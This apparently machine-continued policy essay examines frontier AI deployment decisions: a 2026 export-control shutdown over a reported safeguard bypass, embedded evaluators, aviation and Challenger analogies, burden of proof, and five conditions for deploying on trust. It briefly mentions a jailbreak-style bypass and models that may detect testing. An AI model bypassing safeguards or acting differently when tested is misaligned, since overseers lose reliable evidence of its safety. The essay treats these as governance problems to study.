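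When the restrictions ended, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested could write the same demonstration. One of the eight was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. If that is right, the Amazon report was poor evidence that Fable 5 was unusually dangerous, because researchers would have got the same result from a model that nobody wanted to withdraw. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but CyberScoop also reported that the findings described abilities already available in older models.

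Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, gave the government's account in testimony to Congress in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that this was the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI might still have considered the remaining risk too high, but outsiders can't tell without its assessment.

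The decision to restore the models is no easier to check. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and it lifted all the restrictions four days later. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

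The filter addresses the concern about one technique well, but it does much less to address the concern that people would find other ways past the safeguards, which Anthropic itself expects. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Some may have had little to do with the filter. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the commerce secretary described the talks as ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests, and that Anthropic promised the government more access to future models.

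The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had long advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of a licensing system, because the government acted after release and without agreed thresholds. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* calls for a public process set out in law. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants the process to be transparent and based on technical facts.

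A government may need to act before it can publish its reasons, because a working attack is dangerous to describe. That could justify an emergency order lasting a few days, but it doesn't explain why officials published no assessment once the filter was in place and the models were available again. The public had to trust the government both when it called the models too dangerous and when it allowed them to return.

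### Evaluators inside the companies

Letting outsiders examine the evidence directly also reduces dependence on the developer. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

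OpenAI followed in November with its four embedded assessors, including METR. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. A delay can matter as much as a redaction, because outsiders who see a warning only after a release can't object in time.

With this access, evaluators don't have to rely only on what the developer has written, as some earlier reviews did. They can read internal messages and talk to engineers, and may find a failed test that the developer's report left out. Readers still have to trust the evaluators about anything the company redacts, as they did with METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. A regulator could reduce this problem by reading the unredacted version and checking that the published conclusions follow from it.

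Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its behaviour. METR can only publish, and it works there at Anthropic's invitation. An evaluator that depends on a company for access also has a reason to stay on good terms with that company, even if it never softens a finding.

Even examiners with legal powers can fail to enforce their findings. The US Federal Reserve's 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse found that Fed supervisors had issued warnings but had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems. The bank still had 31 unresolved warnings when it collapsed. Embedded evaluators can supply better evidence, but someone else must have a duty to act on it.

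### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have relied on companies' staff for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets approved manufacturers choose employees who check designs on its behalf. Boeing employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

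A US House committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA and that the FAA had failed in its oversight. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had experienced undue pressure.

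The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2021 that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash. FAA engineers had not seen some of the evidence, so they could not judge it. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary had been less critical in January 2020, finding that the FAA had followed its procedures and that the delegation system was sound but needed improvement.

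But the FAA also did too little when it had evidence. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the aircraft could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. The second crash came less than five months after the first. The FAA could not blame Boeing for misleading it about this decision, because it had its own estimate of the risk and accepted it.

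The comparison with AI is useful mainly as a warning about pressure and missing information. The FAA delegated the work of checking aircraft, but it wrote the public standards they were checked against, and no aircraft could enter service without an FAA certificate. AI regulators have no comparable standards. Under the European code, the developer both writes and applies the criteria, so regulators depend on it more than the FAA depended on Boeing. Embedded evaluators also differ from Boeing's representatives because the developer does not employ them.

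Failures are also harder to notice with AI than with aircraft. News of each 737 MAX crash spread within hours, and investigators could compare the two flights. Harm from a model can take months to appear, and there may be no evidence linking it to the model. AI regulators therefore have a greater need than the FAA did to see the evidence before release.

### Amodei's proposals and their critics

In November, Amodei outlined a set of laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Besides setting a speed limit on AI that improves AI, they would require risk assessments and outside testing for frontier developers. They would also place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

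These laws would make developers supply more evidence and let outsiders check it. Their effect would depend on how much the government had to prove before it could block a model. The Next Web reported in October that under a leaked draft of an earlier bill, which Anthropic circulated in Congress, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill then before Congress.

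If a court interpreted this test as requiring a catastrophe to be more likely than not, it would tolerate a risk of up to 50%. When the possible loss is 10,000 times the benefit, the decision formula allows a risk of only about 1 in 10,000, which is 5,000 times lower. A judge might accept a lower probability when many lives are at stake, but the law would have to provide for that.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December, meaning that companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. The worry is reasonable, because large developers can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than small ones can. Exempting small developers, as California does from most of its requirements, would partly address it. Critics like Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop unconditionally, think the danger is already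 clear enough and that no report from a developer should be enough to let it continue.

Others would regulate AI models like medicines. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security. The developer would then have to persuade a regulator before release, and could not release the model if the evidence was unclear. This would be the clearest way to stop relying on the developer's judgement. But a developer cannot run a trial on a catastrophe the way a drug company can run one on the disease it hopes to treat. The regulator would have to decide how good a safety case must be, or it would end up approving everything or nothing.

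### Where the burden of proof lies

Lawyers distinguish the duty to produce evidence from the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Most AI rules require developers to produce evidence but leave the burden of persuasion with the government.

| Regime | Who has to produce evidence | What happens if it is inconclusive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and code | The developer, in a report to the AI Office | The release goes ahead unless the Commission can justify intervening |
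| California's SB 53 | The developer, in public summaries and reports to the state | The release goes ahead; the state has to prove that the developer broke the law |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer, in similar documents | The release goes ahead; the state has to prove that the developer broke the law |
| US voluntary framework | The developer, if it takes part | Officially, the developer decides |
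| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | The developer, to get a licence, under an unpublished standard | Foreign nationals cannot use the model |
| Amodei's proposed laws | The developer and outside evaluators | It depends on what the government must show to block a model |

When the developer holds nearly all the evidence, a regulator who bears the burden of persuasion may have good reason to worry about a model but be unable to prove anything without the company's records. Putting the whole burden on developers is also a problem, because no developer can answer every doubt that someone might raise.

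Lawmakers could divide the burden between the regulator and the developer. A regulator with a specific and credible doubt would have to state it, in secret if necessary, and the developer would then have to answer it by a deadline or restrict the model. In June, the doubt was about Amazon's bypass, and Anthropic answered with a comparison with weaker models and a new filter. Anthropic published that answer 18 days after the order, but no rule required the government to state its doubt or explain why it accepted the answer.

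## When is it defensible to deploy on trust that the evidence does not justify?

Even when a regulator and a developer share the burden of proof fairly, some doubts about a model will remain after every test they can run, and someone has to decide whether to deploy it anyway. If the likely benefits outweigh the likely losses on every reasonable estimate, the decision requires no trust beyond the evidence. The developer relies on trust by policy when deployment is acceptable on some reasonable estimates but not on others, and it proceeds as though the favorable ones were correct.

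### Evidence that only use can provide

Some effects of a technology appear only when people use it. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, starts from a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, its makers can still change it but do not know what it will do to society. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is hard. Van de Poel proposes treating the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society, with ethical rules adapted from those for medical experiments. If he is right, nobody can have full evidence before a technology is used, and a developer that insisted on it would never deploy anything new.

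Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks the calls to pause AI in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently in the world. He compares studying them to learn about alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says researchers learn a great deal from today's models.

But the need to learn justifies only as much use as learning requires. Researchers can study a model in a laboratory without anyone selling it to banks, and a company that needs to see 10,000 real conversations does not need ten million. Van de Poel's first condition is that there is no other reasonable way to get the knowledge. Small trials can miss problems that arise only at scale, for example when thousands of companies' AI agents start dealing with one another. That is a good reason to enlarge a trial step by step, but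 it doesn't excuse a developer for missing a fault that it could have found in a sandbox.

### The cost of waiting

Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Delay also harms people who didn't agree to it. Suppose a model would speed up medical research enough to save 1,000 lives a month, but releasing it now carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that kills ten million people. Releasing it now would cause 10,000 deaths on average, while a three-month delay would leave 3,000 people to die whom the model could have saved. The delay is worthwhile only if the developer can use it to remove more than 30% of the risk.

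One problem with this argument is that the benefits and the risks usually come from different uses. In this example, a few hundred laboratories might do most of the medical research, so the developer could save most of those lives by giving the model only to them. The benefits may also be as uncertain as the risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

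Defenders of deployment can answer that nobody can list a general-purpose model's good uses in advance, so restricting it to laboratories loses benefits that no one has thought of. That loss is real, but nobody can weigh it against a disaster without some idea of how large the loss is. Amodei has personal reasons to hurry, but he now wants developers to slow down because he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

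### If the careful company stops

Holden Karnofsky led the work on the 2026 policy in which Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argues that making responsible developers slow down alone does no good. Some companies are not far behind, and he expects them to treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would persuade anyone of the danger, because a company that paused in what he calls the "grey zone" would seem to be raising a false alarm. In this zone, a developer can show neither that a model's risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic was in this position with Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons. More than nine months after the release, and despite a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was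 high.

Mowshowitz objects that this argument can excuse releasing almost any model, however risky, because there will nearly always be a more careless rival. He adds that a company that calls cooperation impossible makes others less willing to make sacrifices for safety. Lifland rejects the premise that a pause is infeasible. He wants one as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, followed by negotiations on an international slowdown.

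Karnofsky thinks that if Anthropic slowed down alone in today's conditions, it would probably do more harm than good. He thinks a pause could become the best option if circumstances change, but he doesn't want the company to promise one in advance. Mowshowitz has said he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at serious cost. The training delay that Lotz reported in November is probably too short to count.

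Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But evidence from the grey zone doesn't even show that the risk is high, so it could never show that safe AI is impossible. Whether a company continues or waits throughout the grey zone therefore depends on whether it requires proof of danger before stopping or proof of safety before continuing.

Even if Karnofsky is right, his argument only gives a careful company a reason to keep its research, staff and influence close to the frontier. That doesn't require releasing every model to everyone as soon as its rivals do. Before a company uses this argument for a particular release, it should say what it would lose by waiting two months. If it would lose only two months' sales, competition is not a good reason to release the model now.

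### Risks imposed on other people

Most people exposed to a frontier model's worst risks have no part in deciding whether to release it. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from the view that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, and asks what can override that right. Risk analysts usually answer that the total benefits must outweigh the total risks.

Hansson illustrates the problem with a gas leak at a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only available repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if they send the repairman and ten if they release the gas. Hansson thinks the managers could still rationally refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to place so much of the risk on one person.

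Requiring everyone's consent would go too far the other way. One resident could stop all driving in a city, and the drivers could stop her from heating her house with coal. Hansson looks for a rule in between. People can fairly impose the same risk on one another if all of them gain, as drivers do. They can also exchange different risks, as when two people each live near a factory that makes products the other uses. But a society could meet that standard even if one class took nearly all the risk and gained very little. Hansson therefore requires that each person's exposure be part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

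Frontier AI does not clearly meet this requirement. A farmer who never uses a chatbot would be exposed to an engineered pandemic like everyone else. She might eventually gain from cheaper medicines, but nobody has promised her a fair share of the benefits. A defender could object that no one polled the public before introducing railways or electricity either. That comparison holds for many ordinary uses of AI but not for a pandemic, because the harms from railways and electricity were mostly local and governments could correct them as they appeared.

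### Judgement in the hands of those who profit

A developer can have a financial interest in a model and still judge it correctly. Its staff know the model better than anyone else does, and the companies that make aircraft and drugs also profit from them. But the financial interest matters more when the evidence is too thin for outsiders to check whether it supports the decision. The developer then has to rely more on judgement, and a wish to launch can influence that judgement without anyone noticing.

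Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" under Anthropic's old policy to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he doesn't think it led staff to make unreasonable decisions. His remedy was to remove the requirement to pause so that people could report the risk honestly. Another remedy would have been to keep the requirement and have someone outside the company determine whether the models had those capabilities. Karnofsky's approach may well produce more honest reports, but it leaves the decision with the people who profit from it. As Mowshowitz points out, a company that only has to convince itself can always do so if enough is at stake.

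### How a working assumption becomes a belief

Someone who accepts a premise for one decision can drop it for the next, but may forget that it was only a premise. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas escaped. Engineers had been finding damaged rings after some flights since 1981. Each time, they analysed the damage, judged it tolerable and recorded their reasons, and each safe return made the damage seem more normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that people had mostly followed the rules, which made it harder to see how far their standards had moved.

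Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, noted that officials had been reassured by O-ring damage on earlier flights. Because one ring had eroded only a third of the way through, they claimed a safety factor of three, even though the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all.

An AI developer could make the same mistake. Suppose it assumes, for one launch, that its monitoring will catch a model that misbehaves. Nothing goes wrong, so the next safety case cites the monitoring's good record. By the fourth launch, nobody remembers that the company never tested the assumption. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Chris Painter, who had a related worry about Anthropic's 2026 policy. Painter feared that without thresholds that could halt development, there would be a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment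 sets off an alarm.

Everyone needs provisional assumptions. Hansson observes that an engineer typically questions a few parts of a design at a time and takes the rest for granted, because people cannot keep every uncertainty in mind. But they must be able to doubt those assumptions again. Hansson imagines checking a revolver, finding it empty and saying that he knows it is unloaded. If someone then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can reasonably refuse and talk about probabilities again. A developer should likewise reopen its assumptions when a model becomes more capable or is used for more important work. It is more likely to do so if each assumption has an expiry date, after which someone has to argue for it again.

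### Losses that nobody can undo

The arguments for acting on trust mostly assume that people will survive their mistakes and learn from them. According to Hansson, the usual argument for weighing expected losses also depends on repetition. If compulsory seat belts cut a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will die each year, because chance evens out over many accidents. That reasoning doesn't apply to a nuclear war, because there would not be many such wars over which chance could even out.

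A useful test for deploying a model on trust is whether people could still stop the harm after the first failure. A rule against irreversible losses would forbid both releasing a model and delaying it, because every death is irreversible, including the death of a patient waiting for a cure. If a model recommends a fatal dose, the hospital can stop using it before it kills anyone else. But withdrawing a model that has helped someone release a contagious virus will not stop the virus from spreading.

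For harms like the virus, it is too late to learn from use, so a developer needs good evidence before deployment that the model cannot cause or enable the harm. Without that evidence, the developer needs an explicit estimate of the harm's probability and permission from someone with the authority to accept that risk for others.

### Honesty about the basis of a decision

If a company has accepted only as a working assumption that its model is safe, but announces "we believe it is safe", it deceives its customers even if the model turns out to be harmless, because it tells them that the evidence was convincing. A hospital manager who reads the announcement may drop the second check on the model's prescriptions. She would probably have kept it if the company had written "we could not establish this, and we are proceeding for six months on the assumption that it is true". A vaguer phrase, such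 as "we are comfortable proceeding", can be just as deceptive if the company knows she will read it as a statement of belief.

A company that deploys on trust is being honest if it says so. METR's original proposal for policies like Anthropic's, which Karnofsky quotes, allowed a developer to continue because its rivals were continuing, but only if it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky would now soften that wording, since a developer in the grey zone doesn't know that its work is unsafe. That is reasonable, but the developer should then say that it doesn't know whether its work is safe.

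Honesty alone doesn't make the decision acceptable, just as telling people you are drunk doesn't make it acceptable to drive. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for saying in advance that it would not keep its old promises, but still held it responsible for breaking them. Announcing a decision also isn't the same as asking for consent, and most of the people at risk will never read the announcement.

### Five conditions

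Van de Poel lists 16 conditions for responsible experiments with technology. For deployment on trust, the arguments above support a shorter list:

- The developer states the gap between its evidence and its decision, and explains why it could not close the gap first. Otherwise customers may drop precautions they need, and the developer may forget that it made an assumption.
- The trust covers only named uses and users, and it ends on a fixed date. The need to learn justifies no more use than that, and the date forces someone to defend the assumption again.
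- The developer can withdraw the model quickly, and withdrawal would stop the harm. If it would not, nobody could make use of what the first failure taught them.
- Someone who does not profit from the deployment can examine the evidence and publish a judgement, because a wish to launch has the most influence when the evidence is thin.
- The people at risk have a say, through a body that can refuse the deployment or stop it. They bear a risk that others chose, so the decision has to be one that somebody can justify to them.

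The last condition requires approval by democratically legitimate bodies, not each person's consent. Van de Poel thinks that requiring individual consent would give everyone a veto, and that nobody can give informed consent to unknown risks. Since a majority could vote to place the whole burden on a few people, he adds protection for vulnerable groups and a fair distribution of risks and benefits.

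### An ambulance service tries a new dispatcher

Suppose a developer adapts its newest model to assign ambulances to emergency calls. The developer tests it on 30,000 recorded calls, and doctors find no dangerous decisions. The rate of dangerous decisions on similar calls is therefore at most about 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. In a region with 1,000 calls a day, that would mean at most about three dangerous decisions a month, while simulations suggest faster responses would save five lives a month. But the recordings can't show how callers and crews will react to the model, they include no major disaster, and the model may have detected that it was being tested. The evidence therefore does not yet justify believing the model is safe in live use.

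The developer's first plan is to sell the system to forty regions on two-year contracts. It would announce that it believes the model is as good as an experienced dispatcher, and the regions would pay for the system by dismissing most of their dispatchers. This plan fails every condition. The announcement would hide the gap in the evidence, and the contracts would cover far more use than the developer needs to learn from. Once the dispatchers were gone, nobody could take over if the model went wrong. Only the developer would see the full records, and nobody has consulted the residents.

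The revised plan is a trial in one region that ends after six weeks unless the region renews it. The developer publishes the gaps in its evidence and explains that only live use can show how callers and crews will react. The model handles only ordinary calls, and people take over in any major incident.

All the dispatchers stay on shift, at full cost. They can overrule the model within seconds, and they record which ambulance they would have sent. The regional health inspectorate gets every record. If one call in 10,000 goes dangerously wrong, a random sample of 2,000 calls has only about an 18% chance of including such a call, so the inspectors instead review every death and every call on which the dispatcher disagreed with the model. They publish what they find.

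Callers can opt out by asking for a human dispatcher, but not every resident can, since a patient may be unconscious. The elected regional council therefore holds a public hearing and votes on the trial. It also appoints a panel, including patients, that can stop the trial at any time. The developer agrees to compensate anyone the model harms.

In the third week, the model sends the nearest ambulance to someone with a broken wrist, and a stroke patient waits 25 minutes. The dispatcher had recorded a different choice but did not overrule the model, because she assumed it had information she lacked. The developer points out that more than 14,000 calls have gone well and that the model has probably saved two or three lives. The panel still ends the trial, because the rule agreed beforehand requires it after any such delay.

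The developer has learned that dispatchers defer to the model even when their own judgment is right, which no replay could have shown. It can redesign the system so that a disagreement on an urgent call blocks the model's choice until a person decides. The trial's conditions did not protect the stroke patient, but the trial was still defensible because her elected council had approved it, people like her stood to gain from it, and its limits kept the same failure from happening in forty regions. She is owed an explanation as well as compensation.

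The developer could not meet the same conditions if it released the underlying model to the public while unsure whether the model could help someone make a pandemic virus. Limiting who could use the model would not limit who caught the virus, and withdrawing the model would not stop the virus from spreading.

### Which conditions defenders and critics would dispute

Karnofsky would probably accept that developers should state the gap, since he wants Anthropic's risk reports to describe the risk whatever it is. He would be more likely to resist fixed end dates and stopping rules, because the main lesson he draws from the old policy is that rigid promises are hard to get right and can be very burdensome while adding little safety. He regards outside review as promising but experimental. Anyone who finds the competition argument convincing will also worry about a public veto, because rivals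 without one could move first. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, but none of his five proposed principles for legislation is about giving the people exposed to a particular deployment a vote on it.

Critics would say the conditions are too weak if the developer can change them. Mowshowitz argues that a flexible policy depends on trust in the company that wrote it, and he objects that Anthropic's has no gate that a model must pass before release. He would presumably want someone other than the developer to enforce the end date. Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will probably take many years of slowdown, so a short trial of such a system, even with an off switch, is unlikely to reassure him. Hansson's rule requires that the people at risk get a fair share of the benefits, which none of the five conditions guarantees. Under them, the council in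 the example could have approved a trial in which all the savings went to the developer.

The condition that the people at risk have a say is the hardest to meet for a general release. In an ambulance trial, the people at risk elect the regional council, but no such body exists for a model sold worldwide. Even a vote in the US Congress would leave out most of the people a pandemic could kill. Until there is some way to represent them, a developer has a much weaker case for asking them to bear a risk on trust, and it needs correspondingly better evidence before it releases the model.
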